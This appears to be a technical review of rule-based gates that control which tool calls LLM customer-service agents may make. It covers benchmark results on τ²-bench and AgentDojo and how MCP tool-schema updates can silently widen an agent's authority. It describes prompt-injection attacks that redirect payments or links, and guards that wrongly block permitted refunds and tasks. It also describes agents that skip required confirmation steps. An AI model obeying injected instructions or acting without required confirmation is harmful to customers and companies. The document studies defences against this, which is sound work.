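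Words such as "can" also need checking. The airline's policy lists grounds on which a flight "can be cancelled", such as a booking made within the last 24 hours. NOMOS compiled this into a rule that blocks cancellation unless one of the grounds applies. Yu and colleagues call the rule the contrapositive of the clause, but it follows from the clause only if the list is complete. "You can cancel if you have insurance" doesn't mean that nobody else can cancel. The airline probably meant its list to be complete, but another company's list might contain only examples, and only the person responsible for the clause can settle that.

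### Sign-off and the audit trail

After the review, the owner of each clause should approve its rule. For clause 2, that is the retailer's head of customer support. An engineer can confirm that the predicates work as described but can't decide whether a $190 refund issued in two parts counts as one refund. If a rule resolves a conflict between two documents, the owners of both should sign it. If a clause is left without a rule, its owner should sign a record of that decision, the reason for it, and the control used instead.

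The approval has to cover exact versions of the rule, its bindings, the tools' input schemas and the predicate code, since a change to any of them can change what the gate does. NOMOS repeats some of its structural checks and repairs whenever the gate loads a rule file. This guards against careless edits, but after a repair, the gate enforces a version nobody approved. If a file signed by an owner fails a check, the gate should refuse to load it, keep the previous version and report the problem.

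An auditor should be able to start with a refund and find the requirement behind the gate's decision. For the $640 espresso machine refund that went to a supervisor, the invented retailer could keep two linked records:

```json
{
  "rule": "REF-02, version 4",
  "source": "refund runbook, version 7, section 3.2",
  "clause": "Refunds above $200 and up to $1,000 need a supervisor",
  "binding": "issue_refund, schema version 12",
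  "check_reports": ["structural-88", "solver-41", "replay-63"],
  "signed_by": "head of customer support"
}
```

```json
{
  "call": "issue_refund, order E-20417, 64000",
  "rule": "REF-02, version 4",
  "facts": {
    "customer_authenticated": true,
    "already_refunded": 0
  },
  "decision": "escalate",
  "answer": "approved by support supervisor",
  "result": "paid"
}
```

The decision record has to store the facts as they were when the supervisor made the decision. Once the refund has gone through, the order system will show $640 already refunded, and an auditor who relied on that system might conclude that the supervisor had approved a double payment.

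AWS keeps detailed logs of policy decisions for compliance. A decision log that contains only the rule's name and the outcome isn't enough for an auditor, who also needs the source clause and the approval. NOMOS keeps the clause in the rule, and its compilation report lists every rejection and repair. In the authentication case, for example, the report names the two tools that RESOLVE removed and gives the reason, "tool satisfies the condition it would be blocked by".

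A rule's ID can also help the staff who take over from the agent. In one airline run, a booking failed because of a formatting error, and the gate blocked the retry because the first attempt had used up the customer's confirmation. The agent transferred the case to a person and included the rule's ID in its summary. An employee could use that ID to look up the clause and see that the customer only needed to confirm again.

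Allowed calls need records too, since an auditor who sees only refusals can't find the violations that got through. Under default deny, the record can include the permission that matched. NOMOS allows any call that no rule blocks, so there is no matching rule to record for an allowed call, and the log should at least include the policy version and the facts. LoanLogics, which sells mortgage audit technology, plans to use Greenlight to check its agents against the thousands of policies that lenders receive from government agencies, investors and banks. Its executive Terrell Cassada told Help Net Security that "knowing a loan passed isn't enough", and the company also wants a record of why each decision was made.

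## How much generated policies reduce violations, and what they cost in finished work

A policy that has passed every check and carries every signature can still prevent few violations, or block so much that the agent is hardly worth running. To find out, researchers run the same agent on the same tasks with and without a gate. They mostly use four measures:

- Violation rate: the share of state-changing calls, such as bookings and refunds, that break the written policy.
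- Task success: the share of attempts in which the agent reaches the correct result.
- Consistency: the share of tasks on which the agent succeeds every time in *k* attempts, written pass^k. If it succeeds in *c* of *n* trials, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C counts combinations. An agent that succeeds in four trials out of five scores 0.8 on pass^1 but only 0.2 on pass^4.
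- Refusals of legitimate work: calls that the policy permits and the gate blocks. These are hard to count directly, so many papers report how many harmless tasks the agent still finishes.

An agent that does nothing has no violations, so the violation rate means little without the other measures.

### Simulated customer service

Most of the evidence comes from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service at an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. A language model plays the customer. The agent has the company's written policy in its prompt and tools that read or change the company's database. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added the telecoms part, where the customer also has tools and the agent must guide the customer through steps it can't perform itself.

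According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), an attempt at an airline or retail task passes if the database ends in the right state and the agent has told the customer what she needed to know. The score doesn't cover the steps the agent took, so an agent can still pass if it changes an order correctly but doesn't ask for the confirmation that the policy requires.

In some tasks, the correct result is no change. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) counts 24 of the 50 airline tasks as ones where the agent should refuse the customer's request.

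### What the NOMOS gate changed

Yu and colleagues ran Gemma 4 on the 50 airline tasks five times each and the 114 retail tasks four times each. They counted violations with a separate set of handwritten rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for the retailer, because scoring the gate with its own rules would be circular.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
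| State-changing calls | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Violations | 234 | 3 | 188 | 40 |
| Violation rate | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Violation rate, looser reading | 36.8% | 2.6% | 13.6% | 5.3% |
| Task success | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Success without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

On the strict reading, where each "yes" from the customer covers one change, the gate cuts the airline violation rate 26-fold and the retail rate 4.5-fold. On the looser reading, where a "yes" covers every change the agent has just announced, the reductions are 14-fold and 2.6-fold.

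The ungated agent's most common violation was acting without confirmation, and the confirmation rule accounted for 61% of the gate's airline refusals and 84% of its retail refusals. Almost all the remaining violations came from gaps in translating the policy into rules. All three remaining airline violations concerned baggage charges. In retail, 21 of the remaining 40 broke two clauses for which the compiler had written no rule, one on where refunds may go and the other on exchanging an item for itself.

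Airline task success rose by 8.4 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 18.0. Consistency improved more clearly, with pass^3 rising from 23.0% to 37.0%. Retail success fell slightly, but the change is small enough to be noise.

The last row of the table counts only successes in which the agent broke none of the encoded clauses. In retail, 52 of the ungated agent's 239 successes contained a violation, compared with 11 of the gated agent's 229. This gain depends on the strict reading, because on the looser one the ungated agent's figure is 47.1%, almost the same as the gated agent's.

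The count of wrong refusals also depends on whether one "yes" is enough. Yu and colleagues had a language model review 109 calls that the rules would have refused in otherwise successful runs. It classified 57 of them as permitted, and 48 of those classifications depended on this question.

### Why the airline agent made so few calls

With the gate in place, the airline agent's state-changing calls fell by two thirds, from 353 to 116, while the gate refused 226 attempts. The violation rate per call doesn't measure how often the agent acts, so a gate that allowed only a single correct booking would have a violation rate of zero.

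After subtracting violations on the strict reading, the agent made 119 compliant calls without the gate and 113 with it, so nearly all of the missing calls were violations. On the looser reading, compliant calls fell from about 223 to 113. These counts include calls that the airline's own tools rejected, so the drop doesn't mean that half the permitted work was lost. In retail, compliant calls on the strict reading rose from 423 without the gate to 542 with it.

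When Yu and colleagues put a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, behind the same airline rules, violations fell from 359 of 413 data-changing calls to 2 of 28, and task success rose from 22.8% to 46.8%. But the agent made only 28 such calls in 250 runs. It succeeded in 117 runs, so in at least 89 of the successful ones it changed nothing.

An agent that refused every request could pass up to 24 of the 50 airline tasks (48%), provided it also told customers what the benchmark looks for. Both gated agents score just below that. Yu and colleagues don't report success separately for requests the agent should refuse and requests it should carry out, although they found no decline on tasks where the gate never intervened. Their airline results are therefore strong evidence that the gate stops forbidden changes, but weak evidence that the agent still makes permitted ones. The retail results are better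 evidence that it does, because the agent stayed active and few retail tasks call for a refusal.

### Refusing correctly and acting correctly

Results for ToolGuard, IBM's system for generating guard code, vary considerably with the tasks used to test it. Zwerdling and colleagues tested it on 22 airline tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, chosen because the customer's request breaks the policy. With the guards, success on a single attempt rose from 45.0% to 68.5%, and pass^10 rose from 22.7% to 50.0%. Prompting the agent to reconsider the policy before each action raised pass^10 only to 27.3%, so the guard code helped far more than a reminder. Because the test used only requests that break the policy, it doesn't measure how often the guards block legitimate ones.

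Kang and colleagues later ran ToolGuard as a baseline for PolicyGuard, their own judge-based system, on all 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench. The figures are pass^4:

| Agent model | Guard | All tasks | Should refuse (24) | Should act (26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | None | 46.0% | 75.0% | 19.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | ToolGuard | 52.0% | 87.5% | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 72.0% | 95.8% | 50.0% |
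| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ToolGuard | 58.0% | 100.0% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 48.0% | 75.0% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ToolGuard | 44.0% | 79.2% | 11.5% |

Sonnet already refused almost everything it should, so the guards could add little, and they eliminated more than half of its consistent successes on permitted requests. This suggests that better agents gain less task success from guards and lose more to the guards' mistakes. Guards may still be worth having to prevent rare, serious violations, but a benchmark of 50 tasks can hardly measure that benefit.

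The comparison may be unfair to ToolGuard, because its guards couldn't read the conversation in this test and so couldn't check whether a customer had said yes. Zwerdling and colleagues describe guards that can make this check. PolicyGuard, whose judge reads the whole dialogue, raised pass^4 to 58%, 78% and 60% for the three models without lowering any of their scores on permitted requests.

### Guiding the agent before it reaches the gate

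A gate can block a refund if the agent skipped a step, but by then the agent may already have given the customer wrong instructions. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) presents PolicyGuide, a successor to PolicyGuard that tries to intervene earlier. A model compiles the policy into a graph of steps. Before the agent answers each customer message, another model identifies where every open request stands in the graph and gives the agent the next step.

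With GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier, pass^4 rose from 46.0% to 62.0% on airline tasks and from 19.3% to 61.4% on telecoms tasks. The retail gain, from 59.6% to 61.4%, wasn't statistically significant. Guidance helps most in telecoms because the policies there contain long sequences of diagnosis, instruction and checking. On telecoms tasks where the agent should act, pass^4 rose from 4.2% to 54.9%.

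Kang and colleagues also checked the order of steps in 160 telecoms runs for each system. The unguided agent succeeded and followed every required step in 17.5% of its runs, compared with 56.2% under PolicyGuide. In about two thirds of its successful runs, the unguided agent had skipped a required step or done one out of order.

PolicyGuide's guidance costs about $0.40 per conversation and is advisory. PolicyGuide intercepts the first unauthorised change after a customer's message, but no others until the customer's next message, so an agent can make the change by immediately repeating the call. An organisation that needs a firm limit on refunds would still have to add a separate check that blocks every refund over the limit.

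In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) guarantee that FORGE applies a Datalog policy correctly if every action passes through the monitor, the recorded facts are right, and the policy expresses what its owner meant. Yu and colleagues report that the system raised successful trials from 52 of 90 to 88 of 90 on six selected airline and retail tasks. The two domains contain 164 tasks, so these results are weak evidence about the other 158. According to Kang and colleagues, the published airline policy detects things like confirmation by searching for listed keywords, which may fail when a customer phrases her answer differently.

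### When legitimate work looks like an attack

The clearest cost in finished work appears in AgentDojo's prompt-injection tests. Yu and colleagues ran Gemma 4 on all four of its suites, with and without the NOMOS gate:

| Suite | Successful attacks, no gate | Successful attacks, gate | Harmless tasks finished, no gate | Harmless tasks finished, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
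| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

In the Slack suite, where the agent works in a company's chat system, the first compiled rules checked an argument that most of the tools lack. Some attacks got through, but the agent finished 57.1% of its harmless tasks. A broader condition stopped those attacks by checking every channel, person or web address the agent writes to and allowing only those the user named. With that condition, the agent finished only about 14% of its harmless tasks.

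A typical harmless request is to summarise an article that Bob posted and send it to the team. The user doesn't give the article's address, so the agent has to get it from Bob's message. An attacker's link also arrives in a message that the agent reads. A rule based only on whether the user named the target can't distinguish the two links, whatever its threshold or wording. Most banking tasks don't have this problem because the user names the payee or has paid them before.

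The invented refund agent could have the same problem. If a customer asks for her money back on "the kettle I bought last week", the agent has to look up the order number, and a rule that accepts only order numbers the customer typed would block her refund. The retailer should instead accept any order that its own records link to the authenticated customer. Yu and colleagues haven't tested on AgentDojo whether allowing extra sources like this would let blocked attacks succeed again.

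Whether such a gate is worth its cost depends on how common attacks are and how much they destroy. Roughly, it pays when

f × (fall in attack success) × L > (fall in task success) × V,

where f is the share of tasks that contain an attack, L is the loss from a successful one, and V is the value of a finished task. If one task in 1,000 contains an attack, the loss has to exceed the value of about 180 finished tasks in banking, 1,080 in Slack and 3,080 in the workspace suite. Stolen money can easily meet the banking figure. The workspace figure is harder to justify, because few attacks succeeded there to begin with. If staff can take over a refused task cheaply, V shrinks to the cost of the handover, and the gate becomes easier to defend.

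Losses can also occur when the measured attack success rate is zero. With Llama as the agent, injected payments totaling $41,250 went through in 11 of 140 runs because the banking rule permits payments to people already in the user's transaction history. The benchmark can also overcount successful attacks, because for one goal it scores what the agent attempts. It recorded 10.5% successful attacks for Llama on the Slack suite, although the gate had blocked every malicious call in those runs.

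ActGov, which drafts rules from examples of tasks and attacks, has a milder form of the same tradeoff. Zhang and colleagues tested its human-reviewed rules with four agent models on attacks they had not used to draft the rules. On AgentDojo, attack success fell from between 3.1% and 6.9% to zero, while the share of harmless tasks finished fell by 4 to 14 percentage points, including a drop from 87.8% to 75.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the open-ended tasks of AgentDyn, attack success fell to at most 0.7%. Qwen 3.6 Flash finished as many harmless tasks there as before, but DeepSeek's completion rate fell from 76.7% to 60.0%.

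### Which results can be compared

| System and test | Agent model | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS, 50 airline tasks | Gemma 4 26B | pass^4 | 21.2% | 34.4% |
| ToolGuard, 50 airline tasks | GPT 5.4 | pass^4 | 46.0% | 52.0% |
| PolicyGuard, 50 airline tasks | GPT 5.4 | pass^4 | 46.0% | 58.0% |
| PolicyGuide, 50 airline tasks | GPT 5.4 | pass^4 | 46.0% | 62.0% |
| ActGov, AgentDojo without attacks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Task success | 87.8% | 75.5% |

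The three GPT 5.4 rows can be fairly ranked because they share a model, a set of tasks and a starting point, though the reservation about ToolGuard's missing conversation history still applies. NOMOS can't be ranked with them because it started from a much weaker agent. Its gain of 13.2 points is larger than PolicyGuard's, but GPT 5.4 with no gate still beats Gemma with one. ToolGuard's own figures and FORGE's don't belong in the ranking either, because they come from selected tasks.

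The AgentDojo results also need to be compared carefully. NOMOS and ActGov both reduced successful attacks to zero on some suites, but the agents in ActGov's tests already resisted most attacks without it, and the two evaluations split the tasks differently. Yu and colleagues' rerun of Progent on the banking tasks is a fairer comparison because it tested both defences with the same agent and attacks.

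### How far the evidence reaches

Nearly all these figures come from people testing their own system, or a competitor's as a baseline. The tests cover few domains and use language models to play the customers. The policies are also unusually simple. A τ²-bench agent follows a single document, and the AgentDojo policies that Yu and colleagues wrote are a page each. Real applications must satisfy several overlapping policies at once, as Baracaldo points out, while existing tools tend to handle one at a time. Translation would probably miss more clauses in that setting, and more rules would probably conflict.

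The violation counts also depend on how someone interprets the policy. When Yu and colleagues audited their handwritten retail rules, they found that two clauses weren't properly covered. Covering them fully raised the gated agent's violation rate from 3.3% to 6.9%, although the agent's behaviour hadn't changed. The airline rules, by contrast, count 10 cabin changes as violations that the policy allows, and excluding these lowers the ungated rate from 66.3% to 63.5%. A clause missing from both the gate's rules and the handwritten ones is neither enforced nor counted. Yu and colleagues have published the rules and the audit, but not the compiler or the gate.

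### What a field trial would have to measure

A trial at the invented retailer should randomly assign conversations to the gated agent or the existing procedure. For each conversation, the retailer would record violations, permitted changes the agent made, refusals, and minutes of staff time. It should also record whether the customer eventually got what she was owed, and how long it took. A refund that the gate blocks and a colleague pays an hour later looks the same in a log of refusals as one that is never paid.

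Reviewers should compare a random sample of both allowed and refused calls with the source clauses, without knowing which procedure handled each conversation. Two reviewers should judge each call independently, and the clause's owner should settle disagreements, such as those over how much one "yes" covers.

Overall success depends as much on the mix of requests as on the quality of the rules. Almost half of the airline tasks are requests the agent should refuse, but most people who contact a shop about a refund are probably entitled to one. In tests by Kang and colleagues, ToolGuard raised GPT 5.4's single-attempt success from 86.5% to 96.9% on requests it should refuse, but lowered it from 43.3% to 21.2% on requests it should carry out. In the benchmark's mix, this lowers overall success from 64% to 57.5%. If only 5% of requests should be refused, ToolGuard would lower overall success from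 about 45% to 25%, while PolicyGuide would raise it to about 61%.

The trial also has to be large. If reviewers check 300 allowed refunds and find no violations, the true violation rate could still be about 1%. At 10,000 refund calls a day, the retailer could then be issuing up to 100 improper refunds.

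## How tool changes make a correct policy wrong

A field trial tests a policy against the tools as they were during the trial. The tools' owners keep releasing new versions, so a rule that matched its clause in March may no longer match it in June, even if nobody has edited the policy. The rule fails open if the gate now allows calls that the clause forbids, and fails closed if the gate now blocks calls that the clause permits. A new version can also change what a call does without changing the gate's decision about it, in which case the gate's log shows nothing unusual.

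The invented refund agent can run into all of these:

| Change | Refund agent example | Effect under default deny |
|---|---|---|
| Tool added | `bulk_refund` | Blocked until somebody permits it, then free of the rules tied to `issue_refund` |
| Tool removed or renamed | `find_customer` becomes `lookup_customer` | Mostly fails closed, but rules triggered by the old name fail open |
| Input schema widens | `issue_refund` gains an optional `currency` | Fails open for some currencies and closed for others |
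| Input schema narrows | The server caps `amount` at $500 | The policy stays correct, but the server rejects some approved refunds |
| Argument renamed | `amount` becomes `amount_cents` | Fails closed, except where a permission ignores the amount |
| Behaviour changes behind the same schema | The server switches from dollars to cents | Can look unaffected |
| Another version answers an approved call | The server updates while a supervisor is deciding | Looks unaffected |

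### Tools that appear, disappear or change names

Suppose the payment team adds `bulk_refund`, which takes a list of orders and amounts, so that staff can handle a product recall. Default deny blocks the new tool until somebody adds a permission for the recall. The retailer's existing refund rules, including the prohibition above $1,000, all name `issue_refund`, so none of them applies to `bulk_refund`. With the new permission, the agent could pay 40 refunds of $1,500 each in one call, without a supervisor.

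The gap appears sooner when a permission does not name specific tools. If the retailer has allowed the agent to use everything on the payment server, the agent can call `bulk_refund` as soon as the server publishes it. The same happens with a gate that does not deny by default, such as the one in NOMOS.

A renamed tool usually causes an outage first. If `find_customer` becomes `lookup_customer`, the gate blocks the new name, and customers soon complain. Permitting the new name doesn't fix rules that depend on earlier calls. The authentication rule still requires a match from `find_customer`, so it blocks every refund. Renaming can also make a rule too permissive. Under the retailer's crude version of clause 5, an agent that has read a customer's record may e-mail only that customer. If the gate recognises such reads by the tool's old name, it never records one, and the restriction never takes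 effect.

### Arguments that appear or change names

When the retailer starts selling abroad, `issue_refund` gains an optional `currency` argument, and the server assumes dollars if the agent leaves it out. Old calls still work and the rule `context.input.amount <= 20000` still runs, but 20000 could now mean 200 pounds, which is more than $200. The rules are too strict for South Korean won, which have no cents. A refund of 150,000 won is worth roughly $100, but the gate blocks it because the number is above 100,000.

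Default deny doesn't help, because the $200 permission matches any refund with a small enough `amount`, whatever the call's other arguments. To extend default deny to arguments, the gate has to refuse any argument that wasn't in the schema when the clause's owner signed the rule.

Renaming `amount` to `amount_cents` can make the policy block ordinary refunds and allow prohibited ones, because Cedar then ignores every rule that compares `amount`. Ordinary refunds fail because the rules that permit them are ignored. The billing team's permission for disputed orders still works because it doesn't mention the amount. Since the prohibitions are ignored too, the agent can refund a disputed $5,000 order without asking anyone.

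### The same schema with a different meaning

A schema that declares `amount` as an integer describes whole dollars as well as it describes cents. The payment server can therefore change its unit without changing the schema. What happens next depends on the direction of the switch and on whether the agent knows about it, perhaps because the server updated the tool's plain-language description:

| Switch | Limits in the rules | Agent knows | Agent doesn't know |
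|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars to cents | 200 and 1,000 | Sends 14000 for a $140 kettle; the gate blocks it | Sends 140; the gate allows it and the customer gets $1.40 |
| Cents to dollars | 20,000 and 100,000 | Sends 640 for a $640 espresso machine; the limits let it through without a supervisor | Sends 14000 for the kettle; the gate allows it and the customer gets $14,000 |

The rule that compares each refund with the amount the customer agreed to would catch the espresso machine refund, because the gate recorded her agreement as 64000 and the call contains 640. It wouldn't catch the $14,000 kettle refund, because the recorded agreement and the call both contain 14000.

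The maintainers of one MCP software library avoided this problem when a setting changed from seconds to milliseconds. According to *List TTL Migration*, they removed the old function instead of reinterpreting it, because a silent switch would have turned 60 seconds into 60 milliseconds without causing a compile error. The payment team could likewise rename `amount` to `amount_cents`. Ordinary refunds would then fail immediately, which is inconvenient but easy to notice. Somebody would still have to fix the disputed-order permission before the change.

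### What MCP tells a gate about a change

The MCP specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) recommends that servers send a notice whenever their tool list changes, if they have declared support for it. The example message contains only the notice's name, `notifications/tools/list_changed`, and doesn't show which tool changed or how. According to Model Context Protocol's documentation for its TypeScript development kit, registering a tool, rewording its description and disabling it all produce this same message. To find out what changed, a gate has to fetch the list again and compare it with a saved copy.

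Since the July 2026 version, a client has to request these notices, and the draft text from Model Context Protocol forbids servers to send kinds the client hasn't requested. The changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026) also requires every tool list to include a time, in milliseconds, for which the client may treat it as fresh. McCaffrey (2026), who proposed this field in *TTL for List Results*, calls the time "a freshness estimate, not a guarantee", because the server may change its tools earlier. The proposal's example uses five minutes, so a gate that relies on that number and receives no notice could check calls against an old schema for up to that long. If fetching a new list fails, the proposal lets clients continue with the old one, so the agent keeps working but the gate misses any change.

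Neither mechanism helps with a switch from dollars to cents if the published list stays the same.

### How often real schemas widen

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) studied how the input schemas of public MCP servers change. Its leading example is Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool accepted a command and a time limit and rejected any other field. Version 0.1.35 added `shell`, an optional text field that selects the program that interprets the command.

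Every old call to `execute_command` remained valid, but any policy on the `command` text was written for a particular interpreter. For example, a rule that checks for the deletion command `rm` could miss a deletion written in Python if the agent can select Python as the shell.

Software developers usually check whether an update is backward compatible. If [S] is the set of all argument values that schema S accepts, a change from S to S′ is compatible when

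[S] ⊆ [S′],

so the new version accepts everything the old one did. A permission needs roughly the opposite check. Ameur and colleagues call a change non-amplifying when

π_K[S′] ⊆ π_K[S],

where K is the set of arguments that matter for authority and π_K[S] contains every combination of values those arguments can take in an accepted call. An absent argument counts as its declared default or, if it has none, as a special value that means "the server decides". In the old Desktop Commander schema, `shell` could only be absent. In the new one it can be any text, so the change is compatible and amplifying at the same time.

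An argument carries authority if its value can change what the tool acts on, where data goes, who the tool acts for, or how the action runs. `shell`, a web address that receives results, and the ID of a target project all carry authority, but a page number or a search filter does not.

The researchers installed successive releases of popular servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026, and requested the tool list from each. They received lists from 604 releases of 39 servers. Between successive releases, the input schemas of 1,197 tools changed. Of these changes, 580 were backward compatible, and 412 of those widened what an argument or an object in the schema could accept. Common causes were new fields on objects that had accepted only declared fields, wider ranges of values, and objects that began to accept undeclared fields.

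Most of the 412 changes didn't affect an argument that carries authority. Software that classified arguments by their names flagged 84 of the compatible changes. Two of the researchers independently labelled a blind sample of arguments, and the third settled their disagreements. They confirmed 66 of the 84 and found 10 that the software had missed, so at least 76 changes added or widened an argument that carries authority.

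All 84 flagged changes came from six third-party servers, and none came from the official reference servers. Two servers account for 62 of them. One automates mobile devices and added two arguments for local file paths to 37 tools, and the other tracks software errors and added a regional address to 15. Flagged changes made up 14.5% of compatible changes, but the share ranged from 3.5% to 25.2% when the servers were repeatedly resampled. An organisation can't estimate its own risk from these figures, but it can conclude that a compatible update from a popular server sometimes gives an agent more power.

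### When a change needs a new approval

SchemaCaps is also the name of the researchers' rule for deciding whether an existing approval survives an update. A proxy between the agent and the server applies it to each changed tool:

1. Suspend the tool if the server's identity has changed, or if the server's own hints now present the tool as more dangerous, for example because it is no longer read-only.
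2. Keep the approval if the input schema is identical.
3. Suspend the tool if the software can't compare the two schemas reliably.
4. Suspend the tool if an object starts accepting undeclared fields, or if a required argument or one with a default disappears.
5. Suspend the tool if an argument is new on an object that accepted only declared fields, has become optional, has a different default, or accepts any value it didn't accept before.
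6. Otherwise, keep the approval.

The user can approve a suspended tool's new version, tighten the policy, or refuse. By default, the rule treats every argument as if it might carry authority, so an attacker gains nothing by giving a dangerous argument a harmless name. Users can exempt arguments they know to be harmless, but a wrong exemption can let through a change that dangerously widens what the tool can do.

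A tool keeps its approval when a change only narrows its schema, even if some old calls now fail, because the agent gains no power. If the payment server caps refunds at $500, the retailer doesn't need to approve `issue_refund` again, but it must stop sending its supervisors requests for $640 refunds, which the server will reject.

The researchers calculated how many renewed approvals four rules would have required for tools that existed before each update:

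| Rule | Renewed approvals | Compatible widenings accepted silently |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning the whole definition: ask after any change to the tool's description or schema | 2,004 | 0 |
| Pinning the input schema: ask after any change to it | 1,197 | 0 |
| SchemaCaps | 645 | 0 |
| Compatibility: ask unless every old call still works | 617 | 412 |

Each rule also requires approval for the 907 tools that the updates added, which brings SchemaCaps to 1,552 approvals and schema pinning to 2,104. SchemaCaps requires only 28 more approvals than the compatibility rule, but the two require approval for different changes. The compatibility rule interrupts users mainly when an update would break an old call. Users would have noticed most of those failures without being asked for approval, and the rule would not have alerted them to the new `shell` argument.

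For the refund agent, SchemaCaps would request approval for `bulk_refund` because it is an added tool. It might not flag the new `currency` field, because the retailer's original schema doesn't forbid undeclared fields and so already accepted calls with `currency`, even if the server ignored it. Declaring the field therefore doesn't widen the schema by the definition above, and the existing approval remains valid unless the field has a default. The retailer can prevent this by adding `"additionalProperties": false` to the schema before anyone approves the tool.

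SchemaCaps also ignores descriptions. If the server records its switch to cents only in the description, pinning the whole definition would catch the change and SchemaCaps wouldn't. That protection requires many more approvals, because 807 of the 2,004 concerned changes to a description or title alone. The researchers acknowledge that SchemaCaps also keeps an approval when a server combines a change in behaviour with a narrower schema. Pinning would require a new approval in that case.

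### What the SchemaCaps results leave open

The researchers studied official reference servers and popular packages that run on the user's own machine, with at most 20 releases of each, so the results may not apply to servers reached over the web. They didn't choose the servers at random, refined their classification after seeing the data, and labelled the arguments themselves.

On 600 artificial schema changes, an earlier version of the rule silently kept the approval for 27 of the 330 that amplified authority. The corrected version misses none of them, but it requests approval for 123 of the 270 that amplified nothing. The comparison software can still make mistakes, although a random search for counterexamples found none among the approvals the rule would have kept on the real servers.

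Nobody has measured how many of the 645 approvals real users would consider unnecessary. Ameur and colleagues warn that this many requests over 21 months could lead people to approve without looking. The number may also grow. According to Model Context Protocol, the July 2026 version of MCP lets input schemas use any keyword in the current JSON Schema standard, including conditions that link several arguments. SchemaCaps can't check arguments separately under such conditions, so it requests approval.

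### What clients do when a schema widens

Ameur and colleagues also examined eight products that connect agents to tools or scan those tools for danger. They built a test server that changed its `read_file` tool mid-session. The new version dropped a restriction on which files the tool could read and added an argument for a web address, but kept the same name and description.

| Product | Evidence | Response to a wider schema |
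|---|---|---|
| MCP TypeScript and Python development kits | Test | Send the widened call without a check |
| Vercel AI SDK | Test | No check by default; an optional detector reports any change |
| VS Code | Source code | Approval stays attached to the tool's name |
| Claude Code | Documentation | Permission rules match tool names |
| Claude Desktop, Cursor | Documentation | Not determinable |
| mcp-scan | Test | Compared only the description, so it gave no warning |

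None of the six products whose behaviour could be determined asked for renewed approval when a tool's schema widened. This is less alarming for development kits than for finished applications, because a developer can add a check to a kit. But an organisation that relies on an off-the-shelf client shouldn't assume that "always allow this tool" covers only the version the user saw.

### A call approved under one version and run by another

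Comparing tool lists doesn't protect a call already waiting for approval. For example, the gate holds the $640 refund for the espresso machine as a call with the amount 64000, in cents. While the supervisor is deciding, the payment team installs a version of the tool that reads amounts in dollars. She approves, the gate confirms that the order, amount and schema are unchanged, and the server pays $64,000.

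Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, reproduced this kind of failure with published software. GitHub's MCP server lets an agent create a repository by supplying only a name. The repository is private under version 1.4.0 but public under 1.3.0, so if an operator returns to 1.3.0 after a user has approved the call, the same call creates a public repository. A call that explicitly asks for a private repository is safe under both versions. In read-only mode, version 0.22.6 of DBHub, a database server, refuses a call that would change data, while 0.22.2 carries it out. Comparing the two versions' tool descriptions and schemas doesn't reveal this difference, because they are the same for the affected tool.

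They also tested the whole path with a hosted model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and an artificial tool that had a harmless default recipient. The model wrote a call that left the recipient out. While the call waited for permission, the server changed the default and sent MCP's notice that the tool list had changed. The agent's software kept the original call, and in all 12 delayed calls the action went to the new recipient. The notice didn't help because the software never connected it to the pending call.

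Kim and Kang's remedy is formation-consistent dispatch. When the model writes a call, the host software records the exact server version and configuration behind the tool. It may also record one replacement version, but only if a check shows that this particular call would stay within the approved effects there. The original version runs the call as long as it is available. The gateway may use the recorded replacement only after the original has finished its outstanding work and retired. If A(t) is the set of versions allowed to run a call at time *t*, and A₀ is the set recorded when the model wrote it, then

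A(t₂) ⊆ A(t₁) ⊆ A₀ whenever t₂ ≥ t₁.

Operators can therefore remove a version from the set later but can't add one. If no recorded version is available, the agent has to write a new call and get any required approval again.

The researchers compared this method with simpler ones on six calls that a user had approved under GitHub server 1.4.0. They then retired that version, so that 1.3.0 handled the calls. Three of the calls explicitly requested a private repository, and the other three omitted that setting.

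| Method | Calls completed | Public repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Run only on the original version | 0 of 6 | 0 |
| Allow the other version for every call | 6 of 6 | 3 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 6 | 0 |

Running a call only on its original version is just as safe and much easier to build. The more elaborate method avoids three renewed approvals here. That makes little difference to a retailer that updates its payment server once a month, but it may matter to a company with long queues and daily releases.

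The savings also depend on a profile for each tool, which identifies the relevant source code and lists the effects that code can have. A person has to review each profile. Kim and Kang wrote four profiles and applied them to 32 releases selected around known changes. Twenty-nine needed no adjustment, and the other three went to manual review because the code had a new structure. A profile that omits an effect can lead to the approval of an unsafe replacement. The approach also requires source code, which a company rarely has for a service that someone else hosts.

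### Behaviour that changes under a fixed version number

Recording a tool's version number doesn't guarantee that the tool will keep behaving the same way. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded responses from 59 tools on 16 published MCP servers, then sent the same requests eleven more times over eleven weeks. Every server kept its recorded version number, but the responses of seven tools changed by more than their normal variation.

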